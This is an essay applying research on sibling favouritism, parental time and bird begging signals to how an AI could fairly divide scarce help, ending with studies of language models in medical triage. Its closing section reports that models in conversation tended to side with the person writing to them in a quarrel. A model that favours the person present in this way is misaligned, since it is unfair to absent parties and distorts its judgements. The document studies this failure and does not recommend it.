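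Children's own sense of fairness matters too. The psychologists Amanda Kowal and Laurie Kramer found that children often notice unequal treatment without thinking it unfair, and explain it by differences in age or need. *The Effects of Parenting and Temperament Similarity Among Adolescent Siblings* cites their work among the evidence that treating siblings differently does not always do harm. Cultures differ on what counts as a good reason for unequal treatment. *Perceived parental differential treatment and internet addiction among Chinese adolescents* (2026) notes that some Chinese families may see extra help for a younger child as legitimate, because the old are customarily expected to look after the young.

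Siblings also compete more when they have to earn affection. In the German study, teenagers who felt that their mother's affection depended on their grades or on hiding their anger also reported more rivalry with their sibling. They felt more disfavoured and fought more. Steffgen and colleagues questioned each pair only once, so rivalry might equally have affected how the teenagers saw their mothers.

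This suggests that an AI should be able to give people a reason when it helps someone else first. Jensen advises parents, "Your children will let you know if they think something is unfair", and siblings can do that because they see what the others get. But two users in separate conversations see only their own replies, so they would have much less to resent and no way to notice if something was unfair.

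### How equal shares add up to unequal totals

A parent who splits everything equally every day can still end up giving one child less than the others. Hertwig and colleagues worked this out for several kinds of family. Suppose three children are born three years apart, and each depends on the parents for 18 years. The parents have one unit of care each year and always share it equally among the children at home.

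| Years after the first birth | Children at home | First child's total | Middle child's total | Last child's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 1 | 3 | – | – |
| 3 to 6 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | – |
| 6 to 18 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 18 to 21 | 2 | – | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 21 to 24 | 1 | – | – | 3 |
| **Whole childhood** | | **8.5** | **7** | **8.5** |

The first child has the parents to itself for three years before the others arrive, and the last child has them to itself for three years after the others leave. The middle child never has them alone, so it receives 1.5 units less in total than either sibling, even though the parents never give it a smaller share than any other child at home.

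The middle child's shortfall relative to the others is half the number of years between births, so it grows with wider spacing and reaches 4.5 units when the children are nine years apart. Beyond that it shrinks, because the eldest leaves home before the youngest is born and the middle child gets some time alone with the parents.

The parents could give each child the same total of 8 units only by dividing their care unequally while all three were at home. In each of those twelve years, the middle child would need five twelfths of the care and the other two would share the remaining seven twelfths, which a visitor would take for favouritism.

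Hertwig and colleagues found only one study that measured total care by both birth order and family size. In it, the economist Peter Lindert used time diaries from 1,296 families in Syracuse, New York, to estimate how much care each child received over 18 years. In every group of families with three or more children, middle children got less care than the first-born and last-born. The pattern fits the arithmetic well, but the estimates come from a single city in the late 1960s.

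Totals also don't show when the help arrived. A first baby can have all of its parents' attention, a second baby half and a third baby a third. Later-born children may not make up for that by having years alone with their parents as teenagers. Vaccination records give some idea of what happens. Among British children born in one week of March 1958, 93% of firstborns were immunised against diphtheria, smallpox and polio, compared with 90% of second children, 86% of third children and 79% of those born later.

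The vaccine usually cost these families nothing. Researchers suspect that parents with several children found it harder to get to the clinic. If so, parental time was what Hertwig and colleagues call a gatekeeper, a resource that a family needs before it can use another. An AI that fills in forms and arranges transport might do a lot for people who are entitled to help but never manage to collect it.

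Giving each child the same help at the same age would remove the inequality, but parents can hardly do it, since a newborn with a two-year-old sister can't have what her sister had as an only child. Compromises still leave the children unequal. In a simpler model with four periods of childhood, splitting resources equally in each period gives the first, second and third child 54%, about 42% and 54% of what an only child would get. When Hertwig and colleagues gave the second and third child an extra tenth of the parents' resources in their first period, the shares became 51%, 43% and 57%.

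### What American parents did with their time

Price (2008), in *Parent-Child Quality Time*, found another way that treating siblings equally each day can give them unequal childhoods. He used the American Time Use Survey, in which adults recall everything they did the previous day and who was with them. He counted time as quality time if the child was the focus of the activity or could talk with the parent during it, as at a meal.

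In families with two children, 74% of fathers and 63% of mothers gave both children equal quality time on the day of the survey. When the amounts differed, the younger child more often got the larger one. Parents also spent less time with their children as the children grew up. Quality time with fathers fell from 118 minutes a day at age four to 50 at thirteen, and with mothers from 150 to 60. The elder child's age had the larger effect on how much time both children got, so a seven-year-old with a ten-year-old sibling got a ten-year-old's amount of time.

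Price simulated a typical family with two boys three years apart. Between the ages of 4 and 13, the elder got 7,770 hours of quality time with at least one parent, 40% more than the younger, who got 5,540. The parents probably never noticed, since they had treated the boys alike on any given evening.

Hertwig and colleagues calculated that two children end up with the same total if their parents always have the same amount to give. The parents Price studied gave less as time went on, so the younger child received less in total even in two-child families. Price compared different families at one point in time rather than following the same ones for years, but he matched children by age and by their parents' education and work.

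Another reason for caution is that much of the daily equality may come from activities the children share, such as dinner. In the families with two children, a child's sibling was also present for about nine tenths of the quality time. Parents can read one story to two children, but an hour of home help for Ana is an hour that Ben doesn't get.

Price suggested that the lost time might explain why later-born children do worse on average at school. Monfardini and See (2012) tested this in *Birth Order and Child Outcomes*, using American data on mothers' time and children's test scores. The unequal hours are fairly well established, but accounting for mothers' quality time reduced the differences between siblings' scores only slightly.

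### Busy hours and quiet hours

An AI that splits its help equally among whoever is present could produce the same pattern. Suppose an AI system divides each hour of a nurse's time equally among the people who ring during that hour. Six people who ring at two in the afternoon get ten minutes each, while two who ring at ten at night get thirty each. After ten calls, a cleaner who can only ring in the afternoon has had 100 minutes, and a retired man who always rings at night has had 300. The cleaner is like the middle child, who never has the parents alone.

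Anthropic's decision in March 2026 to tighten limits during weekday mornings in California had a similar effect. Those hours were the afternoon in London and late evening in Tokyo, so someone in London who used Claude after lunch would have reached the limit sooner than someone in Tokyo on the same plan who used it during the working day.

The telephone service could keep a running total for each caller and give more time to those who had received less. This would equalize time over a year instead of an hour, but it would still ignore need. The retired man may be seriously ill while the cleaner only wants to renew a prescription. But the totals would at least show the people running the service how evenly they had divided their time over the year, which they couldn't see from any single hour.

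Price's finding suggests a different check, which is to compare what people received at the same stage, such as the first month after leaving hospital. A new service with few clients has time for long conversations with each of them, and everybody gets less as it fills up. Those who joined late would never get what the first ones did, but the operator would not see this by comparing clients on any given day, because they would all be getting equal amounts.

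### Which causes of favouritism an AI could share

These studies are all about human families, so we can only infer what they imply for an AI. Some causes of favouritism seem able to affect even a machine that feels nothing, while others depend on biology that it lacks.

The effect of an easy relationship is probably the most likely to carry over to an AI. Parents are warmer to children who cooperate. Even without liking anyone, an AI may do better work for a person who explains the problem clearly, answers questions and comes back with the right document. A confused or angry person would then get worse help, even if the AI gave both people the same amount of time.

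Similarity could matter in much the same way. Jensen thinks that most parents connect more easily with one child than another, sometimes because of shared interests. Some groups wrote far more of an AI's training text than others, so it may understand a graduate's account of chest pain better than one written in a dialect. The operator could test for this by giving the AI the same problem in different people's words.

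A carer can also learn to favour those who reward its attention. Balogh's small network earned 3 points of thanks for bringing someone water. If only some people remembered to thank it, such a network would learn to serve them first. A company that trained its AI on users' ratings, or judged it by how often they returned, would run the same risk, because the widower who tells callers he is fine would leave no rating.

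Evolutionary theory predicts that parents will tend to favour their own offspring over stepchildren, because their offspring carry their genes. Kinship has no obvious counterpart for an AI, since no user is more closely related to it than any other. The theory also predicts that parents will give more to children with higher reproductive value, meaning better prospects of surviving and having children of their own. An AI doesn't gain descendants through its users, so this reason for favouring some of them doesn't apply to it.

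A company could still produce a similar tendency in its AI by telling it to put the most profitable customers first, but that would be a choice, unlike the tendencies parents inherited from evolution.

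## Whether loud demands reveal need

Of the four people who want home help, Dev is the best off but asks the loudest, while Chloe asks for less than she could use. A carer often has little to go by except such requests. If people in greater need reliably asked more loudly, the carer could decide whom to help by how loudly each person asked.

Biologists have studied this question in birds' nests for decades. Researchers can control when a chick last ate, film how hard it begs and record which chick is fed next. Doing the same with people would be unethical and impractical.

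### Why a chick wants more than its parents want to give

In 1974 the biologist Robert Trivers argued that parents and their young disagree about how to divide food. *Breeding Behavior, Nestling Growth, and Begging Behavior in the Plain Laughingthrush* briefly summarizes his argument, which rests on relatedness, roughly the chance that two relatives share a particular gene by descent. A parent has a relatedness of 0.5 to each of its chicks. A chick has a relatedness of 1 to itself but only 0.5 to a full sibling.

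A sibling's loss therefore affects the spread of a chick's genes half as much as an equal gain to the chick itself. Natural selection favours a chick that keeps taking food until its sibling's loss exceeds twice its own gain. The parent is equally related to both, so it does best if the chick stops as soon as the loss exceeds the gain. Trivers called this disagreement parent-offspring conflict.

In Daly and Wilson's example, a mother has two pieces of food for two children. She does best by giving each child one piece, but a child's genes do better if that child gets both. It gains 7 units from eating both (4 from the first piece and 3 from the second) and 6 from sharing (its own 4 plus half of its sibling's 4). The child would do better by leaving the second piece to its sibling only if that piece were worth less than 2 units to it.

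The limit on selfishness depends on how closely the young are related. A half-sibling has a relatedness of 0.25, so a chick gains by taking food until the cost to the half-sibling exceeds four times its own benefit. For an unrelated nestmate, this argument sets no limit at all. (No chick does these sums or means any harm. The chicks that behaved this way simply left more copies of their genes.)

### Two accounts of begging

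If parents feed whichever chick begs hardest, a chick that exaggerates will get more than its share. We would then expect every chick to beg at full volume, and parents to learn nothing from the begging about which chick is hungriest. Biologists have two main explanations for why this might or might not happen.

The first is honest signalling, which the biologist Charles Godfray modelled in the 1990s. An honest signal is a display that reliably indicates need to the carer. In Godfray's model, begging harder harms a chick more, and the harm is the same whether the chick is hungry or full. But a hungry chick gains more from the next mouthful, so it does best by begging harder. Each level of hunger therefore produces a different level of begging, and a parent can infer how hungry a chick is from how hard it begs.

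Parejo-Pulido, Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health*, list three drawbacks of begging that might deter chicks from exaggerating their need. Begging could use up energy that the chick needs for growth or for fighting disease. It could take food from present or future siblings, who carry many of the same genes. It could also attract predators, although a predator that finds a nest usually kills the whole brood, including the chicks that begged honestly.

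The second account is scramble competition, which *No evidence that kin selection increases the honesty of begging signals* (Bebbington and Kingma, 2017) describes as a contest in which parents passively give food to the chick with the most conspicuous display. Begging is then more a way to compete than a signal of need. Hungry chicks may still compete harder, so finding that hunger increases begging doesn't decide between the two accounts. But a strong chick could beat a hungrier, weaker one, so a carer who gave in to pressure would reward strength as well as need.

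### The price of an honest request

The biologist John Maynard Smith reduced the problem to a simple game. He named it after Sir Philip Sidney, an Elizabethan soldier who is said to have given his water, as he lay dying, to a man who needed it more. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) uses a version that adds gains and subtracts losses.

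A carer has one item of help to give or keep. The dependent is either needy or healthy, and only the dependent knows which. It can ask for help or stay silent, but asking lowers its own payoff. The carer then decides whether to give. Suppose help is worth 0.8 to a needy dependent and 0.5 to a healthy one, and the carer loses 0.3 by giving it. Their relatedness is 0.5, so each counts the other's gains and losses at half their value.

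Helping a needy dependent is worth half of 0.8, or 0.4, to the carer, which is more than the 0.3 it gives up. Helping a healthy one is worth 0.25, which is less than 0.3, so the carer wants to help only the needy.

The dependent sees things differently. It counts half of the carer's loss, or 0.15, against its own gain, which leaves a net gain of 0.65 if it is needy and 0.35 if it is healthy. Both kinds would like the help. If asking costs less than 0.35, healthy dependents will ask too, and if it costs more than 0.65, even the needy will give up. Only a cost between 0.35 and 0.65 keeps requests honest. In Kane and Zollman's notation, the condition is

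a ≥ c + kd ≥ b

where a and b are the gains from help for the needy and the healthy, c is the cost of asking, k is relatedness and d is the carer's cost.

Now suppose that asking is free. If the carer helps those who ask, everybody asks, and a request reveals nothing. The carer can only go by how common need is:

- If half of the dependents are needy, help is worth 0.65 on average to the person who gets it, and half of that, 0.325, to the carer. That is more than 0.3, so the carer helps everyone who asks.
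- If a fifth are needy, the average gain is 0.56, which is worth 0.28 to the carer. That is less than 0.3, so the carer helps nobody.

The carer changes its mind when a third of dependents are needy. Below that point, people in real need go without because the carer can't tell them from everyone else. (The game has only one dependent at a time. With ten hours and four people, a carer that would like to help everyone who asks still has to choose.)

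Requests can also be partly honest, in what Kane and Zollman call a hybrid equilibrium. All of the needy ask, as do some of the healthy, and the carer grants only some requests. This equilibrium exists when asking has some downside for the asker, but too little to deter the healthy, and when a carer with no information about a dependent's need would refuse to help. The following example uses the numbers above and assumes that a fifth of dependents are needy.

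| Cost of asking | Who asks | Share of requests the carer grants |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0.35 and 0.65 | The needy only | All |
| 0.07 | All the needy and half of the healthy | 20% |
| 0.035 | All the needy and half of the healthy | 10% |
| 0 | Anyone | None |

In the two middle rows, one request in three comes from a needy dependent, so a request is some evidence of need, but only enough to leave the carer indifferent between giving and refusing. The carer has to refuse most requests, because otherwise every healthy dependent would ask. The easier it is to ask, the more often the carer must refuse.

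Full honesty also reduces the benefit of help. A needy dependent loses 0.35 by asking, which leaves 0.45 of the 0.8 that help is worth. The carer values that 0.45 at 0.225, less than the 0.3 it gives up, so in this example the carer would be better off if nobody could ask.

Kane and Zollman simulated evolution in 1,000 randomly chosen games where full honesty was possible, with 1,000 starting populations for each. In almost half of the games, hardly any populations became fully honest. Partly honest signalling evolved much more often in a matching set of games where asking harmed the asker less, and it also prevailed when both a less harmful and a more harmful signal were available.

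In *Maynard Smith revisited*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025) had artificial agents learn the game by trial and error. Most pairs settled on giving without any signal. However, the paper shows runs in which the dependent was either always needy or never needy, so the carer could learn from experience everything a signal would have told it. The result fits cases where need is predictable better than cases where the carer has to find out whether the dependent is needy.

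### How much starling parents can learn from begging

Researchers have long known that hungry chicks beg more, but until recently nobody had measured how much a parent could learn from the begging. Redondo and Parejo-Pulido (2026) measured this in spotless starlings in central Spain in *Effectiveness of multi-component, dynamic begging displays as honest signals of nestling hunger*.

The field observations covered 24 broods of four or five chicks, all six days old. The researchers fed every chick until it was full, put an infrared camera in the nest box and analysed the first three hours after the parents returned, which included 934 feedings. For each visit they recorded which chick begged first, how far each chick stretched on a scale from 0 to 4, and how long each had gone without food.

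In the laboratory, the researchers tested two chicks from each of 25 other nests, keeping each chick in its own artificial nest so that siblings could not interfere. They played a recording of a parent's feeding call 30, 60 and 90 minutes after a meal, filmed the chicks and analysed 1,904 of their calls.

In the wild, hungrier chicks did beg sooner and stretch further. But Redondo and Parejo-Pulido also calculated how much of a parent's uncertainty about a chick's last meal the display removed. A display that revealed the exact time would score 100%, and a useless one would score 0%. Posture scored about 2.5%, begging order scored less than 1%, and the two together scored between 3.3% and 4.1%. (The abstract attributes a figure of under 5% to "posture and calling", but the researchers measured calls only in the laboratory, where they were generally less informative than posture.)

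Chicks at different levels of hunger often looked the same. On average, the hunger levels of chicks in any two postures overlapped by 76%. In the laboratory, chicks stretched fully in 19% of displays after 30 minutes without food, 36% after 60 minutes and 48% after 90. So a fully stretched chick was probably hungrier than one lying down, but a parent could not have told from posture whether a chick had gone 60 or 90 minutes without food.

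Redondo and Parejo-Pulido think the best explanation is pooling, in which animals in different states send the same signal. If chicks can be healthy, needy or desperate, for example, the needy and the desperate might beg identically while the healthy stay quiet. A parent can then pick out the healthy chick but can't tell which of the others is worse off. Such a signal is honest but imprecise, and it need not burden the chicks much, since small differences in hunger don't change how they beg. The starlings' postures worked most consistently as a signal with only two values, down and up.

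Starling parents may need only a rough signal of their chicks' hunger. They delivered a single feeding in about 94% of visits, on average within four seconds of entering the nest. To do this well, they only have to find one of the hungrier chicks. They also favoured heavier chicks and those in good positions. The researchers take seriously the possibility that begging mainly attracts attention. The chicks reached their most extreme posture almost at once and then relaxed, as they might if they were begging to get noticed.

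The figure of under 5% comes from the busiest feeding period of the day, when a chick waited only about 17 minutes between meals, so there was little serious hunger for begging to reveal. The figure also depends on how finely the researchers divide up time. How long laboratory chicks held certain postures scored far higher on the same measure, although hunger explained no more than about 6% of the variation in those times. The evidence seems solid that begging separated very hungry chicks from full ones and did little to rank those in between.

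### When hunger is severe

A Belgian experiment shows how well begging can work when differences in hunger are large. Fresneau, Iserbyt and colleagues (2018), in *Size matters but hunger prevails*, took either the two heaviest or the two lightest chicks from each of 30 blue tit nests and kept them without food for 90 minutes. Foster chicks took their places so that the number of chicks in each nest stayed the same. The researchers then returned the hungry chicks and filmed the parents' next two feeding visits.

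The hungry chicks begged for 4.5 seconds per visit, up from 2.4. They received 66% of the feeds, while the two siblings at the other end of the weight order received 12%. These parents did respond to begging, and it led them to feed the hungry chicks.

Those siblings also begged about 46% longer than before, though nobody had made them hungrier. The extra begging brought them no more food. Fresneau and colleagues had expected the siblings to beg less and leave the food to hungrier nestmates, as barn owl chicks sometimes do. They suggest that giving way may not benefit a chick in a brood of 8 to 14, because letting one meal go hardly improves its chance of getting the next. If people behave similarly, one person's urgent message may be partly a response to someone else's.

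The lightest chicks begged longer than the heaviest ones whether or not they had missed a meal, but their parents gave them no extra food. They may have been signalling a longer-term need that the parents ignored. A carer who compared only how long two chicks begged would have confused a chick that always begs a lot with one that had just gone hungry.

### Whether begging is costly

According to Godfray's model, a chick that exaggerates its need should suffer real harm. Moreno-Rueda and Redondo (2012), in *Benefits of Extra Begging Fail to Compensate for Immunological Costs*, tested this with 24 southern shrike chicks, three from each of eight nests. They fed one chick from each nest as soon as it opened its beak and made the other two beg for longer. One of those two also got extra food, because a chick has little reason to exaggerate unless doing so brings it more food. To measure the immune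 response, they injected a harmless protein into a wing and recorded the swelling after a day.

| Treatment | Begging per hour | Food eaten | Swelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little begging, normal food | 2 seconds | 8.9 g | 1.13 mm |
| Much begging, normal food | 30 seconds | 8.1 g | 0.73 mm |
| Much begging, extra food | 28 seconds | 10.5 g | 0.77 mm |

Both groups that begged more had a weaker immune response, and extra food did not make up for it. Begging had no detectable effect on growth, although an earlier experiment with poorer food had found one.

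Redondo later worked with Parejo-Pulido on the experiment that casts doubt on this result. They made half of 58 starling chicks beg 3.7 times as long per trial as the other half, and fed both groups the same amount. After two days, the groups did not differ on any of 14 measures of growth, stress, immunity and chemical damage to cells. The researchers argue that earlier experimenters had prodded or called to the heavy beggars more often, which might have stressed the birds and weakened their immune systems. In their own experiment, both chicks in a pair travelled together and heard the same recordings.

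This experiment is stronger because it is larger and better controlled, so begging probably does little harm to a well-fed starling. It may still harm chicks that are badly fed or that beg for more than two days.

Begging can be honest even when it does the beggar little harm. Számadó, Czégel and Zachar (2019), in *One problem, too many solutions*, point out that honest begging is predicted to harm the beggar only if the harm does not depend on the beggar's condition. If asking harms liars more, honest dependents might be able to ask without harm to themselves. Parejo-Pulido and colleagues suggest, for instance, that vigorous begging could keep a full chick from sleeping after a meal, while a hungry chick would not be sleeping anyway. Such a signal stays honest because a liar would lose more than it gained.

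### Siblings, strangers and hard times

How reliably a chick's begging shows its need depends on its family. In *Sibling conflict and dishonest signaling in birds* (2016), Caro, West and Griffin compared 60 species using more than 100 studies, according to the University of Oxford's *Young birds less honest when competing against siblings* (2016). They measured honesty by how closely begging matched a chick's long-term need. Chicks were less honest when they had siblings to compete with, when their parents were likely to breed again, and in species whose parents often died or changed partners, which would make later chicks only half-siblings.

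Caro and colleagues attributed the last result to kin selection, in which evolution favours restraint towards relatives. Bebbington and Kingma objected that divorce produces two new families. A chick loses one set of full siblings, with a relatedness of 0.5, but gains two sets of half-siblings at 0.25 each, so the total is the same. When the two researchers reran the analysis using only the chance that both parents would survive, the link with honesty disappeared.

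Levin, Caro and colleagues (2019), in *Honest signaling and the double counting of inclusive fitness*, replied that this counts siblings who would have existed anyway, when only the difference made by one chick's restraint matters. Suppose a chick eats less, which leaves each parent a benefit B to spend on later young. If the parents stay together, full siblings receive 2B, which is worth 2B × 0.5 = B to the chick. If the parents part, the chick gets more half-siblings, but the two sets share the same 2B, which is then worth 2B × 0.25, or half as much.

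Levin and colleagues have the stronger case on the arithmetic, but Bebbington and Kingma's second analysis is still a reason for caution. A parent's death should also make later siblings less related, yet on its own it showed no effect. Both sides agree that chicks exaggerate more when they compete with siblings in the same nest.

Birds that lay their eggs in other birds' nests, such as cuckoos and cowbirds, provide a more direct test of whether kinship affects begging, because their chicks grow up with unrelated nestmates. Briskie, Naugler and Leech, in *begging intensity of nestling birds varies with sibling relatedness*, concluded that more intense begging can evolve when nestmates are less related. But when Rivers et al. (2013) raised brown-headed cowbirds and red-winged blackbirds, a related species that rears its own young, in the same kinds of nest, the cowbirds begged no more intensely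 than the blackbirds.

Lichtenstein and Dearborn (2004) compared the begging of chicks from two parasitic cowbird species with that of their hosts' chicks. All four species begged more when they were hungrier, although some models predict that a parasite should beg at full strength regardless of hunger. So even the parasites' begging gave some information about their need.

Parent birds do not always favour the chicks that beg most. *Unpredictable environments lead to the evolution of parental neglect in birds* (Caro, Griffin and colleagues, 2016) combined 306 studies of 143 species. Parents did not favour these chicks in 17 of the 61 species with relevant data. Hoopoe mothers sometimes push food into the beaks of large, silent chicks while smaller ones beg beside them.

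Food supply explained much of the difference. In good conditions, parents tended to feed the chicks that begged most. In poor conditions they paid less attention to begging and more to body size or bright mouths, which suggest that a chick is likely to survive. In effect, parents who could feed everyone responded to need, and parents who could not responded to something closer to benefit. (A parent's benefit here is surviving offspring, which is no reason for an AI to abandon the weak.)

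Caro and colleagues also mention a simpler explanation. When food is scarce, every chick is hungry and they all beg at about the same rate, so begging no longer helps a parent choose which to feed. The same could happen with messages to a clinic after a flood. If everyone who writes is desperate and says so, the carer learns very little from the urgency of a message at the time when help is scarcest.

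### What changes when people ask an AI for help

The effort of begging and kinship with nestmates limit how much chicks exaggerate their need, but both restraints are weak when people ask an AI for help. Sending another message takes a few seconds, or even less if another AI writes it. Dev can call his problem an emergency as easily as Ana can.

Most of the people who depend on one AI system are also strangers to each other. In the Sidney game, a dependent who didn't care about the carer's loss would ask whenever the gain exceeded the cost of asking. Requests would then stay honest only if that cost were between 0.5 and 0.8, instead of between 0.35 and 0.65. Honesty therefore requires a higher cost of asking, but the actual cost falls to almost nothing.

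Unlike chicks, many people dislike lying, and some would be ashamed to take a stranger's place in a queue. Others ask for too little, like Chloe or the widower who tells callers he is fine. But these restraints vary from person to person, and a carer who helps whoever is loudest puts the people who have them at a disadvantage. The blue tits' behaviour also suggests that exaggeration may spread, as those who were quiet get louder to keep up.

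An organisation could deliberately make asking harder, with a long form for instance, though that would also stop some people who need help badly. It doesn't have to do this where help is plentiful. If the carer in the game lost less than 0.25 by giving, it would want to help healthy dependents too, and nobody would have a reason to exaggerate. Ordinary conversation with a chatbot is close to this. People have a reason to exaggerate when help is scarce, as the nurse's hours are.

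One advantage an AI has over a starling is time. The starling chooses within seconds, but Redondo and Parejo-Pulido found that their computer model estimated a chick's hunger noticeably better when it included the length of the whole display. An AI assigning next week's home help can wait until everybody has finished explaining.

The AI can also remember, if its operator lets it. In the starling laboratory, hunger accounted for only about 2% of the variation in how long the displays lasted, and most of the rest came from lasting differences between chicks and between broods. Somebody who knew each chick's habits could have learned more from a long display. Similarly, a third urgent message this week from Dev means little if he always sends three, but a first call from the widower ought to worry the carer. Memory also lets the AI compare what a person said last month with what then happened.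 Memory helps less with newcomers, or with people who can open a new account whenever they like.

Specific questions can separate people who make the same general plea. A man with three days of insulin left and a man with a parking fine can both write "urgent", but they will give different answers when asked what will happen by Friday without help. Both could lie, but some people who would readily call a problem urgent would hesitate to invent an illness, and a specific claim is easier to check. A pharmacy's record or a district nurse's visit could support it, provided the person agrees to the check. Researchers can test whether current language models use such questions and checks well or simply give in to whoever sounds most desperate.

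The starling evidence also suggests that the AI should not read too much into tone. Scoring urgency from 1 to 100 would probably be more precise than the evidence allows. The evidence does support sorting requests into those that need attention today and those that can wait, then asking questions within the first group.

A parent bird can see how thin a silent chick is and put food in its beak, because the chick is still in the nest. But an AI that meets people only when they write to it knows nothing about those who don't.

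## How current AI systems respond to competing and exaggerated requests

Researchers have tested language models in medical triage, in housing services and in offices where several people instruct one assistant. None of the experiments described here directly measures whether the loudest person gets the most help, but some measure something similar.

### Patients who exaggerate and patients who play things down

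Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, tested whether language models can see past the way a patient talks. They took 100 medical cases, spread evenly over four levels of urgency: emergency (care right now), urgent (care today), observation (wait a day or two and reassess) and routine (an ordinary appointment). They split each case into five to eight facts. A second language model then played the patient and revealed one fact per message, in one of four styles:

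- The accurate patient describes the symptoms plainly.
- The hypochondriac amplifies them and resists reassurance.
- The minimizer plays them down and resists advice to see a doctor.
- The cyberchondriac has found a diagnosis online, possibly a wrong one, and fits every symptom to it.

In the paper's example, two patients have had the same dull ache in the chest for two days. It has spread briefly to the left shoulder and gets worse on the stairs. One is a hypochondriac, who writes that the pain shot into the shoulder and asks whether it could be the heart. The other is a minimizer, who blames a pulled muscle and says he is asking only because his wife insisted. They have the same illness, so they should get the same rating.

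After each reply, the researchers asked the model how urgent the case was and which style the patient had, and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. They tested seven models that anyone can download, from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from 3 billion to 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers whose count is a rough measure of a model's size).

By the middle of the conversation, the strongest models assigned a probability of about 0.80 to the patient's true style, where guessing would give 0.25. The smallest did little better than guessing. But the models' errors in rating urgency stayed roughly the same throughout. A model could identify a patient as exaggerating and still not adjust its urgency rating to compensate.

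The researchers then added the model's own guess about the patient's style to the question about urgency, which reduced the errors of several medium-sized and large models. This would be an easy fix, but it is unclear which part of it worked, because the new question also told the model to look at the symptoms rather than how the patient framed them, and the model had first written out its reasoning about the patient.

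The study doesn't settle whether exaggerating helps a patient. Samanta and colleagues compare how accurate the models were with each style of patient, but accuracy doesn't distinguish ratings that are too high from ratings that are too low. A model might rate hypochondriacs wrongly by giving their complaints too much weight or too little. Too little could be the worse mistake, because an anxious patient may also be having a heart attack.

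The models also made many mistakes with patients who described their symptoms plainly. The larger models recognised nearly all emergencies and did better on routine cases. But each of the seven models got between 54% and 95% of urgent cases wrong, often by rating them as emergencies. Smaller models tended to rate observation cases too high, and larger ones too low. A clinic that relied on these ratings would group many people who need care that day with people who need it immediately. The starlings' begging was similarly imprecise, but the patients' messages contained the information that the begging lacked.

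Talking with the patient made some models' ratings worse. Five of the seven models gave the correct level a probability 0.05 to 0.17 higher when they read the plain facts one by one than when they talked with a patient who described their condition accurately. The two largest models showed no clear difference. An operator using a smaller model might therefore have one copy talk with the patient and another rate a plain list of what the patient said.

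### How much the first complaint counts

Newer models have trouble with conversations too. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on interviews between nurses and patients arriving at an emergency department. The models had to rate each patient's urgency on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent).

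The researchers measured how closely the models' ratings agreed with the correct level, counting large misses more than small ones. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance. The models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 when given a patient's completed record. They did worse when they had to rate the patient from a conversation, and giving them more of the conversation barely helped. This was true of both the 425 simulated conversations and the 50 that clinicians had written.

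In another test on 50 of the simulated conversations, the models and three expert clinicians could choose when to stop listening and give a rating.

| Who rated the patients | Agreement with the correct level |
|---|---|
| Three clinicians | 0.89 to 0.94 |
| Gemma 4 31B, the best model | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.22 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, the worst model | 0.01 |

The clinicians usually waited longer before deciding. Their high scores also show that the conversations held enough information for a good rating.

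Srirag and colleagues deleted or moved parts of the conversations to find out which ones the models relied on. Deleting the first four turns, in which the patient gives the main complaint, changed the models' scores at every later stage. Deleting turns from the middle changed almost nothing. The models could still find the important facts when asked, but they made poor use of them in their ratings. Claude and GPT agreed on an average of 3.8 warning signs in the later turns of the most urgent simulated cases and 1.8 in the least urgent. Yet in the four models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, the probability of the correct urgency level fell as the conversation went on.

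A patient who opens with the worst symptom therefore has an advantage over one who works up to it. A widower who begins by saying he is fine and mentions in his sixth message that he has stopped eating would probably do badly. The researchers varied what patients said first, but not how forcefully they said it. Turning each conversation into a structured record before rating it might help, since the same models did much better with records. Asking a second model to check the first would probably help less, because the six models agreed with each other more than with the correct answer.

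### Details that should not matter

A model that gives too little weight to a patient's later symptoms may also give too much weight to details unrelated to the illness. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested ten downloadable models for this in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*. They took 352 descriptions of children in an emergency department and added one line about, for instance, the family's insurance, language or housing. They prompted the models to ignore such details. They dropped one model because it gave the same rating in all five trial runs for fewer than 4% of the children.

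Among the other nine, an added line changed between 5% and 41% of the ratings. Larger models were not reliably better. GPT-OSS-120B changed 41% of its ratings, while the smaller Qwen2.5-7B changed 16%, or 5% after the researchers trained it further on triage cases.

Some of this was probably a reaction to any extra text. A line stating that the family spoke English changed 19% of the untrained Qwen model's ratings, although it added almost no information. Comparing opposite lines is more informative. That model rated 5% of the children as more urgent with the line about English, and 17% with a line saying that the family needed an interpreter. Mentioning homelessness raised the urgency rating for 16% of the children, and mentioning stable housing lowered it for 18%. The children's illnesses were the same either way, though concern for a homeless child is a decent impulse.

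Aljohani and colleagues also worry that models might rate patients as less urgent when the department is busy. With a line about a night or weekend surge, the specially trained model lowered the urgency of 10.5% of the children, compared with 6.5% with a line about an ordinary weekday. But it also lowered the urgency of 9.9% with a line about a quiet department, so it may have been reacting to the extra words rather than to scarcity.

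One added line, which resembled a loud demand, said that the child was in severe pain, rated 10 out of 10, and could not be consoled. The untrained Qwen model then rated 64% of the children as more urgent, and the trained one did so for 90%. The models were right to respond, because severe pain is a reason for urgency on the scale they were using. But anybody can write "10 out of 10", which makes such reports difficult for a carer to handle, and the trained model, which was best at ignoring irrelevant details, was also more responsive to this one. In the experiment the report was part of the clinical description, so a patient's own claim might carry less weight.

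### Taking the side of whoever is present

The person talking to a model can also gain an unfair advantage without exaggerating. In another part of *BayesBench*, Samanta and colleagues used 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. The models either read the facts one at a time or discussed them with a simulated version of the writer.

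In conversation, the models were less likely to judge the writer at fault, especially early on. Larger models corrected much of this bias as more facts came out, while smaller ones tended to keep favoring the writer. For most models, average accuracy hardly changed, because conversation made them more accurate when the writer was in the right and less accurate when the writer was in the wrong. The added errors are still unfair to the other party to the quarrel, who has no chance to speak.

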